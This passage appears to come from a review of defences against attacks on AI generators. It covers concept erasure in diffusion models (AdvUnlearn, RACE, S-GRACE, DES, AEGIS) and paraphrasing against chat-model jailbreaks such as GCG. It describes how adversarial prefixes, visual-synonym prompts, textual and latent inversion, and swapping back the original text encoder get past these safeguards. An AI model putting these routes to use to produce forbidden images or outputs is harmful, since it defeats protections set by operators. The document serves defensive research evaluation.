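ESD, the erasure method that AdvUnlearn builds on, reverses this contribution for the unwanted concept $c_e$. It trains the model towards the target

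$$\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t \mid c_e) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t \mid \emptyset) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t \mid c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t \mid \emptyset)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta$ is the model in training, $\emptyset$ is the empty prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. When a user names the concept, the trained model steers away from it. The method needs only a short phrase such as "nudity" and no example pictures.

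That phrase is also its weakness, because the training changes how the model responds to one embedding and, as a side effect, to others close by. Other embeddings may still lead to the same pictures, since the formula doesn't cover them and the U-Net may still be able to draw the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk, the program that Zhang and colleagues used for most of their tests, looks for such embeddings by putting a few extra tokens (words or pieces of words) in front of a prompt and adjusting them against the erased model. After ESD had erased nudity, this attack still succeeded 73.2% of the time.

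### Attacking the model during the erasure

AdvUnlearn alternates between an attack and a repair:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_u(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{c' \text{ near } c_e} \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, c')$$

The attacker solves the inner problem. The loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is small when the current model, given the altered prompt $c'$, predicts the same noise as the original model does for the forbidden concept. The solution $c^*$ is therefore the altered prompt that best restores the concept. The defender solves the outer problem, using an erasure loss $\ell_u$ such as ESD's to update the model so that $c^*$ no longer works. Unlike the min-max form of adversarial training, this formulation doesn't require the attacker's and defender's goals to be exact opposites.

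In each of 1,000 rounds, the program starts from a random prefix, improves it over 30 steps and then updates the model once. The prefix doesn't have to correspond to real words, because the search works directly on the numbers that represent a token. Each round takes 79 seconds on one graphics card, so training takes about 22 hours. A version with a single attack step cuts this to three to four hours, but the attack success rate against the finished model rises from 21.1% to 28.9%.

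### What the attacks did to ordinary images

To protect benign prompts, Zhang and colleagues added a second term to the defender's loss:

$$\ell_u(\theta, c^*) = \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{c}}\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t \mid \tilde{c}) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t \mid \tilde{c}) \rVert^2$$

Each round uses five prompts $\tilde{c}$ from a set of 243 short benign ones, each describing a photo of some object. The term penalises the new model when its prediction for one of these prompts differs from the original model's, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this penalty.

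The table shows the results for nudity. FID and CLIP scores come from 10,000 images that each model drew from COCO captions.

| Training | Part trained | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | – | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| ESD with attacks, no retention term | U-Net | 43.5% | 26.48 | not reported |
| ESD with attacks and retention term | U-Net | 64.8% | 19.88 | not reported |
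| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5% | 59.10 | not reported |
| ESD with attacks and retention term | Text encoder | 21.1% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

In the U-Net, copying the attacker harmed ordinary images. Plain erasure raised the FID by 1.5 points, and erasure with attacks raised it by 9.8. The retention term reversed most of this damage but also most of the gain in robustness, undoing about 21 of the 30 percentage points by which training with attacks had lowered the attack success rate.

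Training the text encoder and leaving the U-Net unchanged gave the better result. Zhang and colleagues tried this because the text encoder is smaller and trains faster, and because earlier research had located much of the control over a picture's content there. The encoder can also be moved to other generators. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the transferred encoder cut the attack success rate from 95.7% to 16.2%. In DreamShaper, a less similar model, the rate fell only from 90.1% to 61.3%, and the FID rose by more than four points.

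The text encoder is easily damaged, though. Applying plain ESD to it brought the attack success rate down to 3.5%, but an FID of 59 means it also lost much of its ability to guide ordinary pictures. Two other erasure methods, ScissorHands and EraseDiff, had attack success rates of 7.0% and 2.1% for nudity, but their models produced similar-looking images whatever the prompt. A low attack success rate means little without an image quality score, because a model that can't draw most things is safe from nearly every attack.

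Zhang and colleagues don't report a text encoder trained with the retention term but without attacks, so it is unclear how much of the final robustness comes from the attacks and how much from the choice of network. The weaker result with one attack step suggests that the attacks contribute something.

In the finished method, raising the weight $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300, but it also increased the attack success rate from 13.2% to 36.6%. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.3 for nudity. Even at that setting, the CLIP score is lower than plain ESD's, which is itself below the undefended model's, so the images match their prompts somewhat less well than with either.

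Erasing narrow concepts reduces image quality much less. After AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style, attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the model had an FID of 16.96 and a CLIP score of 0.308. For churches, the figures were 6%, 18.06 and 0.305. In both cases, AdvUnlearn beat plain ESD on robustness and on both quality scores. Training only the first layer of the text encoder was enough to erase styles and objects, but erasing nudity required changing many layers, probably because many prompts that don't mention nudity can still produce it.

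### Which benign prompts the retention term protects

Before training, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to remove prompts from the retention set that were likely to lead Stable Diffusion to sensitive images, such as those that emphasised attractive clothing or named particular body parts. Many of these prompts are permitted, but a nudity defence has difficulty distinguishing them from prohibited ones. When the prompts were left in and the retention set was kept the same size, the attack success rate rose from 21.1% to 38.0%, while the CLIP score improved only from 0.290 to 0.293.

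AdvUnlearn seems to get part of its robustness by giving up protection for the benign prompts closest to the forbidden concept. COCO captions are easy to tell apart from that concept, so scores based on them show little about how well the model works for a life-drawing teacher or a swimwear designer.

The test attacks also resemble the training attacks. Zhang and colleagues call UnlearnDiffAtk unseen because its goal differs from that of the training attack, but both put extra tokens in front of the prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 21.1% of the time against this version of AdvUnlearn, compared with 36.6% when the training attack replaced the prompt and 45.1% when it was added to the prompt's embedding. Some of AdvUnlearn's advantage may therefore come from training on the same form of attack as the test uses. All its training attacks also start from a phrase that names the concept. The AEGIS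 paper later retrained AdvUnlearn on visually suggestive prompts that do not name it.

### RACE: a cheaper attack

Kim, Min and Yang, in *R.A.C.E* (2024), also combined ESD with adversarial training, but wanted a much faster attack. A normal attack considers many steps of image generation. Earlier work had shown that a diffusion model can classify a picture from a single step, and Kim and colleagues found that attacking a single step can also revive an erased concept. RACE moves the concept's embedding by a small bounded amount at one randomly chosen step, then trains the U-Net to treat the moved embedding as ESD treats the original, which in effect erases nearby embeddings too.

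RACE has no retention term, and ordinary images got worse. For nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 80% with ESD to 47% with RACE, while the FID rose from 18.88 to 25.16 and the CLIP score fell from 0.793 to 0.745. For violence, the success rate fell only from 79% to 68%, yet the FID rose by seven points. Van Gogh's style was again the easy case, as the success rate fell from 36% to 4% and the FID rose by only 1.5 points.

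Kim and colleagues also asked the models for objects that had not been erased and measured the share of pictures that an image classifier recognised. This test is more revealing than an average over everyday captions. With parachutes erased, the share was 57% for ESD and 41% for RACE. With golf balls erased, it was 45% for ESD and 35% for RACE, and with churches erased, 57% and 53%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the erased neighbourhood overlaps with nearby concepts.

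Penalising changes to the model's parameters was meant to reduce the damage, but it lowered the FID for nudity only from 25.16 to 24.42, and the attack success rate went back up to 62%. Erasing three near-synonyms as well had the opposite effect, raising the FID to 30.97 and lowering the success rate by just one percentage point. Neither change distinguishes embeddings that lead to forbidden pictures from nearby ones that don't.

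### S-GRACE: choosing attacks by meaning

In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier methods train on the wrong attacks. They wrote 200 prompts that produce nudity, computed their embeddings and measured how far each method's training attacks lay from the centre of those embeddings. The distance was 188 for RACE, 108 for AdvUnlearn and 23 for their own method, S-GRACE. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates followed the same order, at 47%, 21% and 13%. The methods differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that distance is the cause. If it is, many of the earlier attacks trained the model to suppress embeddings that have little to do with nudity, which made ordinary images worse.

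S-GRACE starts its attacks from phrases that a language model lists as related to the concept. As it improves each attack, a second term in the objective keeps the attack's embedding close to the concept's. It then trains only the text encoder, using a loss with three parts: one moves the attack's embedding away from the forbidden concept, another keeps it from moving too far from where it began, and the third holds unrelated prompts in place. This is meant to turn a forbidden prompt into a harmless neighbour, which disturbs the rest of the embedding space less than moving it far away. S-GRACE needs 32 attack examples, compared with 1,000 for AdvUnlearn, and Yin and colleagues report a 90% reduction in training time.

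S-GRACE did little better than AdvUnlearn on ordinary images. In the same tests, its FID was 15.01 against AdvUnlearn's 15.04, and its CLIP score was 29.44 against 29.30. Its main improvement was in robustness, but this did not extend to every subject. Attacks that sought images of illegal activities still succeeded 73.5% of the time.

### Distorting Embedding Space: no attacks at all

*Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (Ahn and Jung, 2025) removes the attacker from training. Its method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), trains the text encoder on 6,911 pairs, each made up of an ordinary sexual prompt and a harmless one. The target for each sexual prompt is the embedding of the harmless prompt least similar to it, shifted further away from "nudity". One part of the loss moves the embeddings of sexual prompts to their targets,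 another keeps those of harmless prompts where they were, and a third gives the word "nudity" the embedding of an empty prompt. Training takes about 90 seconds.

Ahn and Jung expected this to stop attacks that were not used in training, because adversarial prompts should lie in the same region of the embedding space as openly sexual ones. Their measurements support this. Before training, the embeddings of adversarial prompts pointed in roughly the same direction as "nudity", and afterwards they pointed away from it.

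The table puts the methods side by side. The success rates are for UnlearnDiffAtk, and everything concerns nudity.

| Tested by | Model | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 14.05 | 31.34 |
| | ESD | 80.0% | 14.36 | 30.12 |
| | RACE | 47.0% | 16.05 | 29.42 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 21.1% | 15.04 | 29.30 |
| | S-GRACE | 12.7% | 15.01 | 29.44 |
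| Ahn and Jung | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.8% | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| | ESD | 60.6% | 17.75 | 25.30 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 19.7% | 18.94 | 23.82 |
| | DES | 18.3% | 15.44 | 25.52 |

The FID values are comparable only within one team's rows. So are the CLIP scores, because the teams used different scales. None of these papers compares S-GRACE and DES in the same test, so it is unclear which degrades output on benign prompts less. Even differences from a baseline may not be comparable across teams. Going from ESD to RACE raised the FID by 6.3 points in the tests by Kim and colleagues, who used 5,000 images, and by 1.7 points in those by Yin and colleagues, who used 30,000.

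In Ahn and Jung's results, DES resisted UnlearnDiffAtk about as well as AdvUnlearn and did less harm to ordinary images. DES had a lower FID than the undefended model, but that doesn't mean it improved the generator, because its CLIP score fell by almost a point and its pictures followed their prompts a little less closely. When Ahn and Jung extended DES to violence, hate, self-harm and other subjects, the FID rose to 19.10 and the CLIP score fell to 24.90.

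This result weakens the case for copying the attacker in this setting. If ordinary sexual prompts and a well-chosen target give the same protection, the 22 hours of simulated attacks may not be worthwhile. But DES also protects harmless prompts less the closer they are to "nudity". Ahn and Jung designed it this way so that ambiguous prompts could move along with the forbidden ones. As with AdvUnlearn's retention set, the harm falls on hard negatives, the harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones.

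Ahn and Jung's test of one other attack, CCE (circumventing concept erasure), was also weak. CCE learns a new token from example pictures of the concept. It succeeded 6.2% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 5.8% against DES, but only 35.1% against the undefended model. Zhang and colleagues had found a 39.4% success rate against AdvUnlearn with the same kind of attack.

### Routes that don't pass through the prompt

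Attacks like CCE misuse textual inversion, a normal feature that lets users show an image model a few pictures of something, such as their dog, and get an embedding that stands for it in later prompts. Latent inversion, another common tool, runs the generator backwards from an existing picture to the noise that would have produced it, so that the user can edit the picture. Either tool can bring an erased concept back into the model without a forbidden word in the prompt.

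*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao et al., 2025) tested both routes on three erasure methods: ESD and UCE, which use no adversarial training, and Receler, which does so through small modules added to the U-Net. The erased concepts were ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and frogs, and a detector measured how often the erased object appeared in the images. The undefended model drew the object 96.1% of the time when a prompt asked for it.

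| Route | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the object | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learnt on the undefended model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learnt on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Picture inverted on the undefended model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Picture inverted on the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

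Receler's adversarial training worked as intended against adversarial prompts, and also against embeddings learnt on another copy of the model. But an attacker with access to the erased model itself could learn an embedding that brought the object back more than half the time. The training gave almost no protection against inverted pictures.

High rates for inverted pictures partly reflect how well the generator reconstructs its input. They come from the hardest setting, in which the user supplies an empty prompt and a picture that already contains the object, so a faithful reconstruction will show the object again. A user who already has a forbidden picture gains little from getting it back, but the danger is that the model could edit it into new ones. Weng and colleagues conclude that erasure mostly breaks the link between words and images and leaves the model able to draw the concept.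 The results for learnt embeddings, which don't have this reconstruction problem, support that conclusion.

They also propose IRECE, a repair that works during generation. It uses the model's links between words and image regions to find where the erased object is forming, then replaces that region with noise. For pictures inverted on the erased model, this lowered the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. The repair is partial and covers only concepts that the operator has listed.

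Weng and colleagues did not test AdvUnlearn, but its own results show a similar pattern. Training against one kind of attack made that attack harder but left the model partly or wholly vulnerable to others. Against learnt embeddings, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 28% for Van Gogh's style, from 6% to 36% for churches and from 14% to 48% for parachutes. AdvUnlearn had trained against prefixes near the concept's name, while CCE can search a much larger space using pictures.

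Changing only the text encoder also leaves a simpler way around the defence. The U-Net is unchanged and can still draw everything it could before. On a hosted service, users can reach it only through the protected encoder, but anyone who downloads the model can swap the original encoder back in, because it is a separate, freely available file.

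## AEGIS: a defence built from image prompts that name nothing forbidden

Huang and colleagues published AEGIS in July 2026. They built it from prompts that describe something harmless that looks like the forbidden content, such as dark red paint in place of blood. Unlike AdvUnlearn's training attacks, these prompts never name the forbidden concept. Huang and colleagues use them to find the parts of an image generator that turn such descriptions into forbidden pictures, then correct those parts while each image forms. They also retrained three older defences on the same prompts, which helps to show how much of AEGIS's value comes from its design and how much from the prompts.

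### Visual synonyms

The underlying attack comes from *Perception-Guided Jailbreak Against Text-to-Image Models*, which starts from the observation that texts with different meanings can look alike to people once they become pictures. A language model replaces the forbidden word with a harmless phrase for something of similar appearance. Huang and colleagues call the result a visual synonym and define it by two conditions. The first concerns the text:

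$$\cos(E(s), E(b)) - \cos(E(s), E(f)) \ge \delta$$

Here $E$ is the generator's text encoder, $s$ is the visual synonym, $b$ is a comparable benign prompt and $f$ is an openly forbidden one. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first condition requires the visual synonym to be closer to the benign prompt than to the forbidden one, by a margin of at least $\delta$. The second condition requires its picture to move away from the benign picture and towards the forbidden one.

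A filter that checks the prompt or its embedding, such as GuardT2I, has little to detect when the prompt names nothing forbidden. Visual synonyms for nudity led to a flagged image 98% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a defence, compared with 45% for human-written prompts from I2P.

People can also write such prompts by accident. *ForceForget* (2026) points out that art terms, including the names of artists known for painting the human body, can make Stable Diffusion produce nudity. AEGIS alters the picture instead of refusing the prompt, so an art student who uses one of these names still gets an image.

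### Finding the heads that carry the content

As Stable Diffusion removes noise from an image, its cross-attention layers bring in information from the prompt. A region that is turning into a face, for example, may draw mostly on the word "face". Each layer does this with several units, called attention heads, that run in parallel. The layer adds up the heads' outputs, so a researcher can measure or change each head's contribution separately.

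Huang and colleagues chose a plain description of each forbidden concept as a reference, called the anchor, and compared the generator's internal activity for other prompts with its activity for the anchor. In the early steps, the activity for visual synonyms resembled that for benign prompts, but in the middle steps it moved closer to the activity for the anchor. This is consistent with CSTI, which improved detection by waiting until generation had begun.

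To find the heads responsible, they took 60 visual synonyms and 60 benign prompts for each concept and fitted a logistic regression to distinguish the two groups. Its input was the similarity between the generator's activity for each prompt and for the anchor. A lasso penalty pushed most of the coefficients to zero, leaving only the most informative parts of the network. The first fit selected layers, and a second selected heads within the remaining attention layers. About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance. AEGIS steers 9% of the heads for nudity and 11% for violence.

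As a check, Huang and colleagues took the five highest-ranked heads and collected the 20 cases in which each head's output was most similar to the anchor's. For violence, 96 of these 100 cases were unsafe, and for nudity, all 100 were. With five random heads, the counts of unsafe cases were 19 and 9. The highest-ranked heads also picked out openly forbidden prompts, which the regression had not used.

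The benign prompts in this procedure were easy because GPT-4o was told to write diverse and straightforward descriptions. The regression therefore never had to separate a prompt that uses ketchup as a visual synonym for blood from one that actually asks for ketchup. If AEGIS leaves benign prompts that resemble harmful ones unaffected, that must be mostly because of the steering.

### The push and its gate

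Suppose a selected head produces the output $v$ for the user's prompt and $a$ for the anchor. AEGIS replaces $v$ with

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v \rVert\,\hat{a}, \qquad \omega = \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{\cos(v, a)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the unit vector in the anchor's direction, and $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of the head's output. The strength $\alpha$ scales the push. The gate $\omega$ is zero when the output is at right angles to the anchor or points away from it. It rises in proportion to the similarity until the similarity reaches $\beta$, and then stays at 1. AEGIS repeats the calculation for every selected head at every step.

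If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were both 1, the formula would remove exactly the part of a positively aligned output that points along the anchor. Huang and colleagues found this too weak because the forbidden content persisted. They set $\alpha$ to 6 for nudity and 4.5 for violence, and $\beta$ to 0.01 for both.

The low value of $\beta$ makes the gate close to an on-off switch, much less gradual than it appears from the formula. A similarity of 0.005 opens it halfway, while 0.01 and 0.5 both open it fully. For nudity, a fully open gate subtracts a vector six times as long as the head's own output, so the head then contributes mostly the opposite of the anchor. A benign picture avoids the full subtraction only where the selected heads' outputs have almost no similarity to the anchor, although Huang and colleagues describe the gate's corrections to benign prompts as subtle.

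The choice of heads matters for image quality. When Huang and colleagues steered random heads instead, the FID rose to 260 for nudity and 549 for violence, meaning that image quality had collapsed. Attacks on these generators succeeded at most 1% of the time, so a low success rate alone does not show that AEGIS found the right heads.

AEGIS doesn't require retraining the generator, but it increased the time per image from 3.11 to 3.99 seconds. Anyone running their own copy of the model can leave it out, as they can with a filter.

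### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

With AEGIS, the success rate of visual synonyms for nudity fell from 98% to 3%. The CLIP score fell from 30.85 to 30.21 and the FID rose from 68.58 to 68.99. The defence also worked against attacks that were not used to choose the heads. Their success rate fell from 45% to 2% on I2P, from 73% to 1% on MMA-Diffusion and from 94% to 9% on Ring-A-Bell. For violence, the success rate of visual synonyms fell from 65% to zero.

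The quality scores come from only 1,000 COCO captions. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) shows that the ranking of two models can reverse as the number of images changes, even when the models share an architecture. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated radiology images, found FID fairly repeatable at a fixed sample size, so comparisons within one table are still somewhat useful. But an increase of 0.41 in FID is too small to mean much. The 0.64 fall in CLIP score is better evidence of a small loss, and it is about a third of the fall with AdvUnlearn.

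Huang and colleagues compared AEGIS with 16 earlier defences but left one, SalUn, out of the results because it damaged images so badly. The table shows a selection of the results for visual synonyms and nudity. The two middle columns give the number of body parts the detector found across the 89 test images. "Head pruning", by Nguyen, Phan and Doan, also looks for attention heads tied to harmful content, but removes them altogether. ConceptPrune removes individual neurons.

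| Defence | ASR | Genitals, female breasts, buttocks | Male chests, bellies, feet, armpits | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 116 | 136 | 30.85 | 68.58 |
| ESD | 80% | 62 | 77 | 30.58 | 69.41 |
| Receler | 20% | 5 | 15 | 30.13 | 70.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | 17% | 6 | 20 | 28.80 | 77.37 |
| Head pruning | 12% | 8 | 7 | 30.90 | 68.31 |
| ConceptPrune | 11% | 4 | 11 | 30.63 | 72.25 |
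| AEGIS | 3% | 4 | 1 | 30.21 | 68.99 |

AEGIS has the lowest attack success rate, but much of its lead over the best alternatives comes from how Huang and colleagues defined success. They counted an image as unsafe if NudeNet, an automatic detector, found any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies. On the parts that most policies would treat as nudity, AEGIS and ConceptPrune each have four detections, and AdvUnlearn has six. AEGIS differs mainly in also removing bare armpits and midriffs. A company with a very strict policy might want that, but it would make the model less useful to a swimwear designer.

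Detector errors add to the uncertainty. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested NudeNet, possibly in a different version from the one used for AEGIS, on AI-made images and measured an F1 score of 0.596 for sexual content. F1 reflects both missed images and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. MultiHeaded, the classifier that judged violence for AEGIS, scored 0.533 on violent AI-made images. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that MultiHeaded agreed with human labels on 73.5% of 400 images. They also found that another classifier labelled 99.4% of damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe, so a defence can seem safer simply because it damages images.

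Errors of this size could hardly explain the fall from 98% to 3%, but they could well change the order of the defences at 3%, 11% and 12%, which are only eight images apart. The same team also ran every comparison, and it used the older defences' default settings, which were not chosen with visual synonyms in mind.

SafeClip, which replaces the text encoder with a safer one, reduced the success of visual synonyms for violence from 65% to 5%, with a CLIP score of 30.48 and an FID of 67.30. For nudity, it still let through 49%. The violence result also casts doubt on the idea that visual synonyms succeed because their text looks harmless, since a defence that works only on the text should then do badly. At least in these prompts, text and picture seem to be much less completely separated for blood than for nudity.

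### A newer generator

Huang and colleagues repeated the search for heads on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AEGIS reduced the success rate of visual synonyms from 54% to 2% for nudity and from 51% to 4% for violence.

AEGIS was much less effective on FLUX.1, a newer model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net and processes text and image together in joint attention layers. Visual synonyms for nudity still succeeded 39.7% of the time, down from 85.4%, and Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 47.8% of the time. For violence, visual synonyms succeeded 26.3% of the time, down from 57.9%. In the nudity tests, ordinary images hardly changed, with a CLIP score of 30.80 against 30.56 and an FID of 67.56 against 67.49.

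The other defences Huang and colleagues tried on FLUX.1 did worse. Ahn and Jung's DES, for example, let through 82.1% of the visual synonyms for nudity. Joint attention may spread a concept over more heads than cross-attention does, which would make AEGIS's steering of a few heads less effective, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

The FLUX.1 result for Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts also looks wrong. The paper reports an undefended success rate of 86.32% for both the nudity and violence prompts. That is 82 of the 95 nudity prompts, but no whole number of the 235 violence prompts gives that percentage. The weakest defences let through only 37% to 39% of these violence prompts, although they hardly differed from the undefended model on the other violence tests. The true undefended rate may therefore have been much lower, which would make the fall to 12.3% much smaller than reported.

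Visual synonyms may also be a bigger problem for generators that understand language better. Leng and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five image-generating multimodal language models. The language models produced unsafe images more often, partly because they could interpret indirect prompts that the diffusion models turned into garbled pictures.

### Retraining the older defences on the same prompts

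AEGIS had an advantage in the main comparison because it used visual synonyms to choose its heads, while the other defences were built without them. Huang and colleagues therefore added visual synonyms to the training data of ESD, AdvUnlearn and ConceptPrune and retested all three defences. Each cell in the table gives the results before and after retraining.

| Defence and concept | ASR | CLIP score | FID |
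|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, nudity | 79.78% → 0% | 30.58 → 29.56 | 69.41 → 70.45 |
| ESD, violence | 29.75% → 0% | 30.57 → 29.56 | 68.91 → 70.45 |
| AdvUnlearn, nudity | 17.00% → 0% | 28.80 → 29.59 | 77.37 → 70.24 |
| AdvUnlearn, violence | 23.00% → 6.74% | 29.56 → 29.85 | 78.39 → 82.87 |
| ConceptPrune, nudity | 11.24% → 6.74% | 30.63 → 29.85 | 72.25 → 82.87 |
| AEGIS, nudity (not retrained) | 3.37% | 30.21 | 68.99 |
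| AEGIS, violence (not retrained) | 0% | 30.66 | 66.70 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the older defences improved safety but clearly reduced utility. ConceptPrune fits that description, since its FID rose by more than ten points and it stopped only four more of the 89 prompts. ESD fits it less well, since it went from failing on 71 of the nudity prompts to failing on none, while its CLIP score and FID each got worse by about one point. AdvUnlearn's nudity results contradict the claim, since all three measures improved. For violence, its CLIP score rose slightly and its FID got worse by 4.5 points.

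Even this mixed picture may be unreliable, because two sets of figures appear twice. AdvUnlearn's results for violence after retraining are identical to ConceptPrune's for nudity on all three measures. Their shared rate of 6.74% matches 6 of the 89 nudity prompts, but no whole number of the 121 violence prompts gives it. The figures probably belong to ConceptPrune, in which case AdvUnlearn's real result for violence is unknown and its worse FID may be a copying error. The retrained ESD also has the same CLIP score and FID for both concepts. Its scores before retraining differ between the two, which counts against the explanation that one model had learnt to suppress both.

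In the remaining comparisons, ConceptPrune clearly did much worse on benign prompts, ESD did somewhat worse, and AdvUnlearn on nudity did no worse. AdvUnlearn may have improved because the new prompts were better training examples than its usual ones, which carry artificial prefixes. That would fit Yin and colleagues' argument for choosing attacks by meaning.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that AEGIS performs well because it finds the right heads and steers them adaptively, and not simply because it has seen visual synonyms. Their own attack success rates suggest otherwise. After retraining on visual synonyms, ESD and AdvUnlearn both reached 0% for nudity, compared with 3.37% (three prompts) for AEGIS, so the examples alone were enough to stop this attack. AEGIS's advantage for nudity is a CLIP score about 0.6 points higher than those of the other two methods and an FID 1.3 to 1.5 points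 lower.

AEGIS's advantage could be larger on measures the experiment left out. The table doesn't show how the retrained defences perform against other attacks, and ESD had previously let through 96% of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts. The same language model also wrote both the training and test synonyms under the same instructions, so a retrained defence might have learnt to recognise that model's typical wording. AEGIS does have good results on three other sets of prompts.

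### Testing on hard negatives

The strongest argument for AEGIS would be that it spares harmless pictures that resemble forbidden ones. Other researchers have found that concept erasure often fails to do this. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this failure and found that even the best methods distorted permitted concepts that looked like the erased one. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) adds that most benchmarks measure how thoroughly a method erases a concept but do little to test its effect on similar, permitted concepts.

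Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for benign prompts that would look like violence or nudity, such as a chef chopping tomatoes or a shop mannequin in beige shapewear. They scored the resulting images with CLIP. AEGIS scored highest of any method, with 35.32 for nudity and 34.77 for violence, while undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 33.12 and 33.26. AdvUnlearn scored 31.14 for nudity.

The test had only five prompts for each concept. AEGIS also scored 2.2 points higher than the undefended model, which is suspicious because a defence that left these pictures alone would score the same. Either AEGIS changed the pictures or the scores are very noisy. Any changes may have made the images match their prompts better, for example by making a mannequin look less like a person, but AEGIS would still have failed to preserve what the generator would have drawn.

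The head pruning result is more informative about how to test defences. Head pruning scored 30.90 on everyday COCO captions, slightly above the undefended model's 30.85. On the hard negatives for nudity, it scored 30.73, 2.4 points below the undefended model and the lowest of all the methods. With five prompts, this could partly be chance, but it is what we would expect if tests on everyday captions miss the damage.

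For the retrained defences, Huang and colleagues give no scores on hard negatives, only sample pictures that look distorted or overly cautious. Their claim of a clear utility cost would be most convincing here, but a few chosen pictures cannot show how often such damage happens, or whether retraining improved AdvUnlearn's results on hard negatives, as it did its other scores, or made them worse.

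### An attacker who knows which heads AEGIS steers

Huang and colleagues also simulated a white-box attacker with full knowledge of the selected heads and their anchors. The attack adjusts the embeddings of a few tokens at the end of a prompt to minimise

$$L = \delta\,L_{\text{eva}} + (1 - \delta)\,L_{\text{proxy}}$$

The evasion loss $L_{\text{eva}}$ is small when the selected heads show little activity in the anchor's direction, which keeps the gate closed. The proxy loss $L_{\text{proxy}}$ is small when the altered prompt stays close to the original, which is meant to preserve its forbidden effect. The weight $\delta$ balances the two losses and is not the margin in the definition of a visual synonym. The attacker optimises the prompt on a surrogate of the generation process, then runs the result through the defended model.

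As $\delta$ increased, the attack became better at avoiding the selected heads, but the prompt moved sharply away from the original. The attack's success rate stayed near zero at every setting. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads carry the forbidden content, because prompts that avoided them no longer produced it.

That interpretation is plausible, but it also shows why the attack was weak. If the selected heads are the main route to forbidden content, an attack that keeps their activity low also suppresses the content it is meant to produce. Neither loss rewards producing a forbidden image. UnlearnDiffAtk does aim for one, and would use any route it found, including the roughly 90% of heads that AEGIS leaves alone. Huang and colleagues did not test AEGIS against UnlearnDiffAtk, or against the learnt embeddings and inverted pictures of M-ErasureBench.

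## Paraphrasing and counter-instructions: using the attacker's technique on every request

Unlike AEGIS, which has a gate meant to spare benign prompts, the simplest defences for chat models change every request before it reaches the model. They reword it, scatter punctuation through it or add text to it, as attackers do. Because these defences don't change the model, a company can use them even with a model it rents from someone else. But benign users get slightly worse answers and some refusals.

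Most of these defences target jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

### Paraphrasing the prompt

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested paraphrasing against GCG in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. GCG uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that stops the model from refusing when added to a harmful request. They had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model received it. A paraphrase tends to keep the request and drop the string, because the string has no meaning to preserve.

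Paraphrasing removes the attack string, but the model still has to refuse the harmful request that remains. On the open model Vicuna, paraphrasing cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without an attack string. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% for plain requests. On Alpaca, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca answers 95% of plainly worded harmful requests.

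Paraphrasing every prompt lowered scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers to ordinary instructions. Scores fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. These are small models from 2023, and a better paraphraser would probably lower scores less today.

### Where the loss arises

Some of the loss occurred because Jain and colleagues limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which cut detail from long requests. In a few cases, ChatGPT answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received that answer as the user's request and thanked the user for the information.

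Jain and colleagues suspected that paraphrasing would do more harm to prompts that teach a task through worked examples. A paraphraser can easily change the format the examples are meant to show. They did not test code separately, but the risk is similar. If a user asks why a program fails, a paraphraser that tidies the program may remove the bug.

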